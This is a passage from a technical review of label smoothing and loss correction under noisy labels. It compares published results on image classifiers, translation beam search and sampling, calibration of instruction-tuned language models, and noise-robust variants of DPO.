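Smoothing improved all four networks and backward correction harmed them, but these results depend on the strength used. On CIFAR, every method did better at strengths well above the noise rate. At those strengths, backward correction beat one-hot training, and loss correction generally had the highest accuracy. On ImageNet, smoothing at its best strength raised accuracy only from 70.9% to 71.6%, while forward correction raised it to 73.4%.

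The gain came partly from memorising fewer wrong labels. On the mislabelled CIFAR-100 training images, the ResNet-32 trained on one-hot targets predicted the incorrect training label 17.9% of the time and the true class 39.9% of the time. With smoothing at ε = 0.2, these figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Smoothing also raised accuracy on the correctly labelled training images, from 86.8% to 88.3%.

Lukasik and colleagues suggest that smoothing works by shrinking a network's weights. For a linear model with a squared loss and centred data, they show that it multiplies all the weights by 1−ε. Scaling all the weights equally never changes which class scores highest, so this cannot explain a gain in accuracy. In their example with cross-entropy, however, mislabelling 5% of one class pulled the boundary between two classes towards that class, and either smoothing or a penalty on the weights moved it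 back. This fits Beck and colleagues' finding that a penalty on the logits changes the direction of a linear classifier's weights as well as their length.

Label noise may also change the advice on knowledge distillation. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, smoothing the teacher raised the student's accuracy by 0.5 points with a ResNet-32 and 1.3 points with a ResNet-56. Lukasik and colleagues report much larger gains of 6.5 and 9.1 points on CIFAR-10, but these may be overstated because their baseline figures for distillation on that dataset are the same as those for one-hot training without distillation.

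### When negative smoothing wins

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, ask which value of ε is best if it may be negative. Their answer follows from the fact that noise already smooths the labels. Let ρ be the share of wrong labels, so that α = Kρ/(K−1), and let ε* be the best smoothing strength on clean data. To leave the average target where it would have been without noise, ε must satisfy

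1 − ε = (1 − ε*)/(1 − α)

For ten classes, this gives:

| Wrong labels, ρ | Best ε if ε* = 0 | Best ε if ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| 9% | −0.11 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| 40% | −0.80 | −0.62 |
| 60% | −2.00 | −1.70 |

The first column shows the results of backward correction. If some smoothing helps on clean data, a little label noise can replace that smoothing, and beyond a certain noise level the best smoothing weight ε becomes negative. The derivation averages over all possible noisy labels, so it doesn't account for a model memorising the particular labels it was trained on.

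The formula worked well on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes. With 40% wrong labels, accuracy was 86.4% at the predicted ε of −1.14, 82.4% with one-hot labels and 81.0% at ε = 0.2. Overestimating the noise can greatly reduce accuracy, since on clean labels ε = −1.14 lowered it from 88.2% to 72.4%.

The results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR are more mixed. The brackets show the best ε of each sign:

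| Dataset and noise | One-hot | Best positive ε | Best negative ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% (0.8) | 88.9% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% (0.6) | 84.5% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% (0.4) | 77.4% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20% | 88.3% | 90.5% (0.4) | 89.7% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 30% | 86.3% | 87.9% (0.4) | 88.3% (−0.4) |
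| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% (0.4) | 58.4% (−4) |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% (0.4) | 46.5% (−6) |

Negative smoothing clearly outperforms positive smoothing under heavy symmetric noise. At 20% noise, the two perform equally well when the noise is symmetric, and positive smoothing does better when it is asymmetric. The best negative values are also far from the formula's −0.29 to −2, and according to the formula a positive ε of 0.8 should not help. Something other than restoring the average label must therefore contribute to these gains.

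The results of negative smoothing also depended heavily on when it began. Wei and colleagues usually got their best results with negative smoothing by training for 120 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy, then applying it for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001. On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, ε = −0.4 reached 89.6% accuracy with this warm-up and 19.7% without it. Early in training, the method pushes a network towards extreme confidence before it has learned which patterns are reliable.

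Neither positive nor negative smoothing was the best way to handle the noise. In the same tests, early-learning regularisation, which Liu and others designed to stop networks from memorising, reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, compared with 77.8% for negative smoothing.

### Four methods on the same images

Lu and colleagues compared label smoothing, the confidence penalty, soft bootstrapping and backward correction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20% and 40% symmetric noise and 20% asymmetric noise. (They call the confidence penalty "energy regularized loss".)

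On CIFAR-10 test images, with 20% symmetric label noise in training and all coefficients at 0.7, smoothing and the confidence penalty kept confidence below 0.5 for nearly every prediction, while soft bootstrapping and backward correction put most predictions close to 1. With the coefficient at −0.7, smoothing and the penalty instead produced very high confidence in most correct answers and lower confidence in wrong ones.

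All four methods improved on plain cross-entropy at suitable strengths. The reversed forms of smoothing and the confidence penalty beat it at most of the negative values tested. But ordinary smoothing also did very well under symmetric noise, provided ε was 0.8 or 0.9. A model therefore does not need high confidence to reach high accuracy under noise, since two nearly opposite settings of smoothing both work.

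With ten classes and label smoothing at ε = 0.9, the target gives the labelled class 0.19 and every other class 0.09. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the network has learned only the shared patterns, memorising one wrong label would lower the loss on that example by 3.8 with one-hot targets but by only 0.06 with smoothed targets, which leaves little incentive to memorise. This much smoothing also makes the first gradients from correct labels ten times smaller, so the network learns more slowly.

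### Two theorems and their assumptions

To explain why extreme smoothing works, Lu and colleagues measured how far a network's weights moved during training with 40% symmetric label noise. At ε = 0.9, the weights stayed close to their starting values, much as they did with a penalty for moving away from them. Both methods kept test accuracy higher than ordinary training did.

Their theorem on extreme smoothing assumes symmetric noise, a squared loss, a near-zero initial output and a network so wide that it behaves like a linear model in its weights. It bounds the error on clean data by

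(A + B)/(1−ε)

where A depends on how complex the true labels are and B shrinks as the training set grows. The bound shows that learning from noisy labels is possible, but it is tightest at ε = 0 and ten times looser at ε = 0.9. Under the same assumptions, the trained network's output is also linear in the targets. Smoothing then multiplies every class's output by 1−ε and adds the same amount to each, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. The benefit seen in experiments must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the softmax or changes in the network's features.

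The theorem on confident predictions covers soft bootstrapping, backward correction and the two reversed methods. If a model's predictions are always nearly one-hot, the losses for all K possible labels should add up to nearly the same total on every example. Symmetric errors would then add a constant to the expected loss without changing which model is best. If the total varies by at most δ, the best model under noisy labels has an expected clean loss within

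2ρδ/(K(1−ρ) − 1)

of the best possible. For ten classes and 40% noise, this is 0.16δ.

The theorem requires symmetric noise below (K−1)/K, training that reaches a global minimum of the expected loss, and a δ that shrinks to zero as predictions become one-hot. Ordinary cross-entropy fails the last condition. With ten classes, a prediction that gives each wrong class a probability of 10⁻⁶ is almost identical to one that gives each 10⁻¹², but their cross-entropy losses summed over all ten possible labels differ by 124. High confidence on the training set doesn't protect against wrong labels either, because a network that has memorised them all is also confident. The global minimum assumption excludes memorisation, which is the main problem in practice.

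### The ProSelfLC experiments

ProSelfLC, as described earlier, gives more weight to the model's own predictions as training proceeds and as they become more certain. Wang and colleagues compared it with the other methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training, with the highest accuracy reached during training in brackets:

| Method | No noise | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 60% |
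|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.5% (74.8%) | 61.9% (68.4%) | 47.6% (63.0%) | 32.2% (55.9%) |
| Label smoothing | 75.6% (75.9%) | 68.4% (70.8%) | 57.6% (64.8%) | 41.9% (54.0%) |
| Confidence penalty | 75.1% (75.5%) | 66.1% (69.5%) | 54.1% (63.9%) | 38.8% (55.0%) |
| Soft bootstrapping | 75.1% (75.3%) | 68.5% (69.6%) | 61.1% (63.7%) | 45.4% (54.5%) |
| ProSelfLC | 76.2% (76.3%) | 72.8% (72.8%) | 68.4% (68.4%) | 58.8% (59.0%) |

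ProSelfLC has the highest accuracy in every column, and it barely declines from its peak. Most of its advantage comes from that stability. At 40% noise, it finishes 20.8 points above cross-entropy, but its peak is only 5.4 points above cross-entropy's peak. At 60% noise, cross-entropy peaks slightly higher than label smoothing, the confidence penalty and soft bootstrapping.

The peak accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they come from the test set. But Wang and colleagues tuned each method on trusted validation labels, and they could have used the same labels to decide when to stop training. For anyone with such labels, cross-entropy with early stopping is a stronger baseline than cross-entropy trained to the end.

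### Does low entropy deserve the credit?

Wang and colleagues conclude that their results support minimising entropy over penalising confidence, but entropy alone does not predict how the methods rank in accuracy in their plots for 40% asymmetric noise. This noise swapped labels between two of the five classes in each broad category, so only about 16% of all labels were wrong. ProSelfLC's result seems to support their conclusion, since it had the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy, and by the end it fitted only about 12% of the wrong labels. But smoothing and the confidence penalty, which had the highest entropies, came next in accuracy, ahead of soft bootstrapping and cross-entropy.

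ProSelfLC also differs from a confidence penalty in more than entropy. It can replace the top class in a label, and it follows a schedule that protects early learning. Wang and colleagues also ran some of the methods with and without sharpening the mixed-in prediction, which separates some of these effects. These are the results at 40% symmetric noise:

| Method | Test accuracy | Average confidence |
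|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.5 | 57.6% | 19.9% |
| Confidence penalty | 54.1% | 42.3% |
| Soft bootstrapping, not sharpened | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| Soft bootstrapping, sharpened | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| ProSelfLC, not sharpened | 65.7% | 15.6% |
| ProSelfLC, sharpened | 68.4% | 80.7% |

Without sharpening, ProSelfLC had the lowest confidence in the table but still beat every rival method, and it led cross-entropy by 18.1 points. Sharpening increased that lead by 2.7 points, to 20.8. It also greatly raised confidence, leaving the network overconfident by about 12 points. Low entropy in the trained model therefore seems to help, but it cannot be the main reason for ProSelfLC's success.

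The confidence penalty and unsharpened soft bootstrapping had almost the same accuracy and confidence, although the penalty should lower confidence and bootstrapping should raise it. A stop-gradient would explain this, because it gives both methods the same gradient. The clean-data results from the paper's earlier version suggest that the code had no stop-gradient then, so it may have changed between versions. If the code did use a stop-gradient here, this comparison does not test entropy minimisation against a working confidence penalty.

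Label smoothing may also have been at a disadvantage because it wasn't tried at high enough strengths. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% at ε = 0.125 to 57.6% at ε = 0.5, the highest value in the comparison, and Lu and colleagues found that 0.8 or 0.9 worked best on CIFAR-10. A fairer experiment would give every method the same corrected labels and schedule, and vary only the weight on entropy.

Outside image classification, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell membrane proteins from water-soluble ones. They gave random labels to 2,877 of the 6,622 training proteins. Cross-entropy reached 84.2% accuracy, label smoothing and the confidence penalty 89.4% each, soft bootstrapping 89.6%, and ProSelfLC 92.2%. ProSelfLC was overconfident by 7 points, with an average confidence of 99.2%, while smoothing and the penalty were underconfident by 9 and 11 points.

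### Errors that people make

Real labelling mistakes are rarely symmetric. If 30% of cats are labelled "dog" and none are labelled "fox", the average label for a cat is (0.7, 0.3, 0) over cat, dog and fox. Negative smoothing subtracts the same amount from "dog" and "fox", so it cannot restore (1, 0, 0). Mistakes also depend on the individual image, which a single noise rate for each class cannot describe. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), which studies such mistakes, notes that little theory explained why smoothing had outperformed loss correction.

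Wei and colleagues tested both signs of smoothing on Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with automatically generated labels, and on CIFAR-N, in which people relabelled the CIFAR images:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Backward correction | Best positive smoothing | Best negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | 68.9% | 69.1% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 87.8% | 88.1% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
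| CIFAR-10N, one label per image | 85.0% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 77.7% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.5% | 57.1% | 55.8% | 58.6% |

Negative smoothing beats positive smoothing on every dataset, but by less than a point on all except CIFAR-100N. Both beat cross-entropy by four to five points on the first four datasets. The baseline figures come from a public leaderboard, so differences in training may explain part of that gain. The choice of sign seems to matter less for realistic errors than it did under heavy symmetric noise.

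ProSelfLC reached 73.9% accuracy on Clothing1M, where about 38% of the training labels are wrong, and 74.5% on a subset with equal numbers from each class. On Food-101N, which has 310,000 food photographs, it reached 86.6%, compared with 81.4% for cross-entropy and 85.6% for the best competing method listed. Wang and colleagues did not include smoothing or a confidence penalty in these comparisons. Wei and colleagues reported 73.4% for positive smoothing on Clothing1M, so ProSelfLC's advantage over it there may be small, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

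### Accuracy and calibration can diverge

Methods that improve accuracy on noisy labels may harm calibration. In Lukasik and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, one-hot training had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111. Smoothing lowered it to 0.108 at ε = 0.1 but raised it to 0.156 at ε = 0.2, even though the higher setting gave better accuracy. Forward and backward correction at a strength of 0.2 had ECEs of 0.165 and 0.266. Both corrections made the network more confident in true and wrong labels alike.

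Two studies from 2026 found similar conflicts with other losses. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) tested generalised cross-entropy, which shrinks the gradient from labels that the model gives a low probability. When that probability is 0.01, the loss, at the strength used in the paper, shrinks the gradient on the label's logit from −0.99 to about −0.04. With 20% label noise, generalised cross-entropy gave the highest accuracy, 46.2%, but also the worst ECE, 0.37, compared with 0.28 for ordinary cross-entropy.

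Horowitz and Gal found the opposite trade-off with NeSCal, which penalizes differences between predictions for similar images. They tested two networks on CIFAR-100 with 20% and 40% symmetric noise. NeSCal lowered ECE in all four cases but improved accuracy in only one. With a ResNet-50 at 40% noise, ECE fell from 16.0% to 9.7% while accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.0%. They had tuned the method on clean data and did not retune it for noise.

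Temperature scaling can correct confidence after training only if the held-out labels are reliable. Suppose a ten-class model is right 90% of the time, but symmetric noise has corrupted 20% of the held-out labels. Its predictions will match only about 72% of those labels, so a temperature fitted to them will tend to pull its average confidence towards 0.72, far below its true accuracy. *LWCal* (2026) found that several standard corrections become unreliable when held-out labels are noisy, and proposed giving less weight to labels that conflict with the model's scores. A small set of carefully checked labels would avoid the problem, and could also be used to decide when to stop training.

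## Does label smoothing keep language models calibrated?

In published tests, label smoothing makes fine-tuned language models better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with little loss of accuracy. It also makes a model underconfident about whole sentences, because a small cut in the probability of each word compounds over a text. Nobody seems to have tested its effect on the confidence expressed in the wording of a model's answers.

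### A uniform target over 128,000 tokens

A language model is a classifier whose classes are *tokens*, meaning words or pieces of words. Translation models have often had about 32,000 classes, and Google's open Gemma 2 models have 256,000. At each position in the training text, the one-hot label is the token that comes next.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, uniform smoothing gives each token a probability of 0.1/128,000, or about 1 in 1.3 million, and leaves 0.9 on the observed token. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by 13.96. The target has an entropy of 1.50 nats, of which 1.41 come from the 127,999 tokens that share the remaining 0.1.

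After "The capital of France is", uniform label smoothing gives "Lyon" the same target probability as a Chinese character or a fragment of program code. *Language Model Prior for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) calls uniform smoothing an uninformative prior for this reason. It instead adds a loss term that pulls a translation model's predictions towards those of a separate language model, which gives more probability to words that usually follow the preceding text.

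Sampling from an ideal smoothed model means drawing a sensible token nine times out of ten and a random one from the whole vocabulary the rest of the time. The chance of producing 100 tokens without a random draw is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003. Real models do not match the target this closely, and most text-generation software discards very unlikely tokens. Still, the calculation shows why Meister and colleagues found that smoothing suits methods that search for the most probable text better than methods that sample.

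### Worse perplexity, better translations

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained its translation models with label smoothing at ε = 0.1. It reports that smoothing raises perplexity, because the model learns to be more unsure, but improves accuracy and BLEU. The third column below is calculated by assuming that smoothing only multiplies the probability of each correct token by 1−ε, which would raise perplexity by a factor of 1/(1−ε).

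| ε | Perplexity | Perplexity from the lower probabilities alone | BLEU, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 5.19 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 5.84 | 25.7 |

Perplexity rose by less than the calculation predicts. Either the smoothed models had learned more about translation, which would be consistent with the higher BLEU, or their predictions did not fully match the smoothed target. The gain in BLEU is small compared with the gain from dropout, whose removal lowered BLEU by 1.2 points.

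Müller and colleagues trained a Transformer with label smoothing. Its next-token predictions were already so well calibrated that changing the temperature made both calibration and BLEU worse.

### Small errors multiply over a sentence

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *DC-MBR* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 30-token translation that a model has learned perfectly. Without smoothing, the model gives it a probability of 1. With ε = 0.1 the probability is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and with ε = 0.2 it is about 0.1%.

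This matters for *beam search*, which builds several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable ones. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, point out that smoothing adds ln(1−ε) to a translation's log-probability for every token, −0.105 at ε = 0.1, and so favours short outputs. The extreme case is an empty translation, which consists only of the token that marks the end of a sentence. An ideal smoothed model gives that token a probability of at least ε/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. An empty translation therefore outscores any translation longer than

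ln(ε/V) / ln(1 − ε + ε/V)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 120 tokens, even if the model is certain of every word. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens raises the limit to about 133. With the smaller vocabulary and ε = 0.2, it is only 53.

Real models are less certain, so the empty translation becomes more probable than the correct one at much shorter lengths. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) measured the average log-probability per token of correct translations in four language directions. Smoothing lowered it by 0.10 or 0.11 in each direction, almost exactly the predicted 0.105. For a 20-word translation from German to English, the log-probability is about −8.0 without smoothing, which is higher than the empty translation's −8.9. With smoothing it is −10.2, which is lower than the empty translation's −9.4.

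Shi and colleagues then ran a very wide search, keeping 512 partial translations at a time, on 200 sentences per direction. Smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43% to 52.5% for German to English, and from 2% to 3% for Japanese to Chinese, so most of the problem exists without smoothing. They trace the rest to the end marker, which is the same token after short and long sentences. When they gave each sentence length its own marker, at most 2.5% of outputs were empty, but they also exempted these markers from smoothing.

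Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, likewise report that smoothing improves calibration but worsens the problem of empty outputs. They replace the softmax with *entmax*, a function that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Models trained with it rarely gave the empty translation any probability.

Ordinary translation systems avoid most of this harm by searching narrowly and correcting for length. Liang and colleagues left out the length correction to expose the bias. When the search kept 4 partial English–German translations, BLEU was 40.3 without smoothing and 40.0 with it; when it kept 200, the scores were 38.2 and 37.2. They then reversed the mixing after training by subtracting a small constant from every probability, setting negative results to zero and rescaling the rest. With a constant of 10/V, the wide search reached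 39.0, compared with 38.2 for the model trained without smoothing. The best constant was often well above the theoretical ε/V, so the correction probably also removes other noise from the tail of the distribution.

### Calibrated tokens, underconfident sentences

Liang and colleagues also checked calibration for sets of whole translations. For each source sentence, they added up the probabilities of the 200 translations that the search returned. In a calibrated model, the average total should match how often the human reference is among the 200. For English–German, the reference was there 13.6% of the time, but the average total was 9.7% for the unsmoothed model and 3.1% for the smoothed one. For English–French, the unsmoothed model's average total was 9.8%, very close to the 9.4% of cases where the reference was among the 200. The smoothed model's average total was only 2.5%, although the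 reference was there 9.5% of the time.

This is compatible with the good calibration that Müller and colleagues found for single tokens. If a model underestimates each token's probability by 4%, the error hardly affects the token-level ECE, but it compounds over a 30-token sentence and makes the sentence's probability 70% too low.

The damage is worst for methods that rely on samples. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* draws several translations from the model and picks the one that agrees best with the others. Yan and colleagues measured quality by BLEURT, a learned score for which higher is better, on English–German translation:

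| ε | Beam search | 10 samples | 50 samples | 50 samples, lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 17.1 | 21.0 | 69.8 |

Label smoothing barely affects beam search but severely degrades sampling. Lowering the temperature fixes nearly all of this without retraining, because the tail consists of many tokens whose logits are far below the top one's. With 128,000 tokens, a temperature of 0.8 widens the ideal logit gap from 13.96 to 17.45, which raises confidence in a token that should be certain from 0.90 to 0.997. The probability of the 30-token sentence then rises from 4% to 90%.

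### Instruction tuning and multiple-choice questions

Today's assistants start as *base models*, which learn to continue text, and then go through *instruction tuning*, further training on examples of instructions with good responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found the tuned versions visibly more overconfident. They then tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1:

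| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
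| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases, and the largest loss of accuracy was 0.8 points. ECE also fell in every case on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, although Mistral and Gemma have identical figures on HellaSwag after Alpaca tuning, which looks like a copying error. The comparison doesn't include one-hot training followed by temperature scaling, the baseline that did best on images, so it doesn't show whether smoothing works better than a fitted temperature.

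The confidence ceiling of 0.9 cannot explain these gains if confidence means the model's probability for an answer relative to the other options. If the answer is certainly B, the model at the smoothed optimum gives "B" 0.9 and the tokens "A", "C" and "D" about 0.0000008 each. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of B is 0.999997. Almost all the probability smoothing takes from the label goes to tokens that aren't options, so rescaling restores it. True probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two options would also be practically unchanged after rescaling. The benefit must come from how the model behaves on questions unlike its training examples. Smaller logit gaps in training probably lead to smaller gaps between the options on those questions, as they seemed to do in image classifiers.

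Huang and colleagues argue instead that smoothing keeps a model's features diverse. They cite a bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data that is tighter when features are less redundant, and evidence that fine-tuning makes features more redundant. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the image experiments of Müller and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, in which smoothing pulled the features of each class into a tight cluster and removed detail.

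### Why smaller models gained less

When Huang and colleagues tuned 1B, 3B and 8B Llama 3 models on the same data, smoothing clearly improved the 8B model's calibration, but helped the 3B model much less and the 1B model least. They attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model can be. The last layer computes logits by multiplying a vector of D features by a weight matrix. If each feature is at most σ_h in size and the matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor of σ_C, the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C σ_h.

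The most confident prediction within that limit has one high logit and V−1 equal low ones. The gap between them is

M = ρ√(DV/(V−1)) ≈ ρ√D

and the top probability is 1/(1 + (V−1)e^(−M)). The entropy of this prediction is the lowest that the model can reach. It rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls as D grows. Take ρ = 0.3 as an invented example. With 128,000 tokens, a model with 4,096 features can reach a confidence of 0.999, while one with 2,048 features can reach only 0.86. That is already below the smoothing ceiling, so there is no overconfidence for smoothing to remove. With 32,000 tokens, the smaller model could reach 0.96.

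The algebra is sound, but it matters only if real models come near the limit, and Huang and colleagues give no measured values of ρ for the models they tuned. Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 features and a vocabulary of 256,000, so by their argument it should have trouble becoming overconfident. Yet it had the highest ECE on MMLU after ordinary tuning and gained the most from smoothing. They attribute this to *softcapping*, a function in Gemma 2 that squeezes large logits into a fixed range, and say that it lowers the entropy limit, but smaller logits raise that limit. The finding that smaller Llama models gain less may well hold, but its cause is unsettled.

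### The memory cost of smoothing

Label smoothing is easy to add to an image classifier, but with a large vocabulary, computing the loss takes a lot of memory. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, the model produces about two billion logits. Recent software avoids storing them by working through the vocabulary in blocks. It keeps a running total for the softmax denominator and otherwise needs only the logit of the correct token. Smoothing also needs the average of all the logits, which this software did not compute.

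Huang and colleagues wrote a routine that adds up the logits while each block is in fast memory and then discards them. These are their measurements for computing the smoothed loss and its gradients:

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 104.9 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 16,000 MB | 62.3 ms |
| Their routine | 1,164 MB | 72.9 ms |

The best existing method without smoothing used the same 1,164 MB and took 72.4 ms, so smoothing now adds almost no memory use or running time. Models without softcapping can also use a shortcut. Each logit is the product of the features and one token's weights, so the average logit is the product of the features and the average weights, and a program can compute it without using the individual logits.

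### Languages absent from the tuning data

A follow-up from January 2026 asked whether the effect carries over to other languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned similar models on the Tulu 3 and OpenHermes datasets and tested them on two translated exams. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten. The table gives average ECE:

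| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU: base | One-hot | Smoothing | MMLU-ProX: base | One-hot | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
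| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

On GlobalMMLU, tuning worsened every model's calibration, and label smoothing reversed most of that change. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not contain, tuning without smoothing raised confidence but did not change accuracy, and smoothing reduced this increase. Smoothing changed average accuracy on GlobalMMLU by at most 0.3 points.

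Smoothing helped less on the harder MMLU-ProX. It still lowered ECE each time, but Llama's ECE fell by only 0.006 and 0.015 and stayed around 0.15. Mistral was better calibrated after tuning than before, which contradicts the general claim that tuning harms calibration in all languages. Smoothing during tuning therefore limits the overconfidence that tuning adds, but does little about miscalibration already in the base model.

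### Whole answers and stated confidence

Multiple-choice tests measure the probability of a single short choice, but most people ask for open-ended answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) studies how fine-tuning affects 12 ways of scoring confidence in a whole answer, such as the average probability of its tokens or the agreement between repeated samples. It tests six models on translation, question answering and school mathematics, for 216 combinations of score, model and task. Here "calibration" means how well a score ranks answers by quality, so adding a constant to every score would not affect the result.

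Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). This nearly even split may partly reflect a sign error in the entropy scores. After tuning, average token probability ranked answers better in 13 of its 18 combinations, while average token entropy ranked them worse in the same 13, by nearly the same amounts. High entropy means low confidence, so we would expect these opposite results if the sign of the entropy scores had not been reversed.

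The paper's finding about individual answers does not depend on these counts. Average token probabilities gradually rose during tuning, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of test examples. Measuring confidence by agreement between samples tended to produce the opposite error, in which confidence fell although the answer had improved.

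The study does not test label smoothing, which would plausibly slow the upward drift in confidence. But lowering average confidence does not improve how well confidence ranks answers, and Xia and colleagues found that smoothing made this ranking worse in image classifiers. For whole outputs of a language model, the direct evidence is still Liang and colleagues' finding that smoothing caused severe underconfidence in translation.

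A model's output can also include a stated confidence, such as "90% sure". Huang and colleagues discuss such statements in the multilingual study but do not test them, and note that whether they reflect a model's real confidence is poorly understood. There is little reason to expect smoothing to correct them. If the training text contains "90", the smoothed target still makes "90" by far the most likely token, so the model learns to produce the same number with slightly lower probability.

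### Current practice and smoothed preferences

Smoothing was standard in translation, but Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not yet widely used in fine-tuning large language models. The memory-saving software left smoothing out, which also suggests that not many users needed it. Leading companies publish few details of their loss functions, so it is hard to know whether they use smoothing now.

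Smoothing has a clearer use in *preference tuning*, where a model learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) treats each pair as a two-class problem. Let h be the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to a reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response. DPO models the probability that people prefer the preferred response as σ(bh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and b is a scale. Its loss is −ln σ(bh), which keeps falling as h grows, just as cross-entropy does with a one-hot label.

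*Conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share ε of the preferences are the wrong way round:

L = −(1−ε) ln σ(bh) − ε ln σ(−bh)

With two classes, this is label smoothing at a strength of 2ε. The loss is lowest at σ(bh) = 1−ε, so at ε = 0.1 training stops widening the margin when bh reaches ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Above that value, such as at bh = 3, the gradient narrows the margin.

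Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased, because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on correct preferences. Their *robust DPO* changes a sign and rescales:

L = [−(1−ε) ln σ(bh) + ε ln σ(−bh)] / (1−2ε)

Robust DPO is backward correction for two classes. At ε = 0.1, the target is 1.125 for the preferred response and −0.125 for the rejected one, so the margin again has no limit. The robust DPO paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions that include a model linear in its features, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs and grows by a factor of 1/(1−2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are. In its experiments, robust DPO withstood artificial flips better than conservative DPO, both in writing film reviews with a given sentiment and on a dataset of helpful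 and harmless dialogue. The method needs an estimate of the flip rate and assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be wrong. *RE-PO* drops this assumption by estimating how likely each label is to be correct and weighting the pair accordingly.

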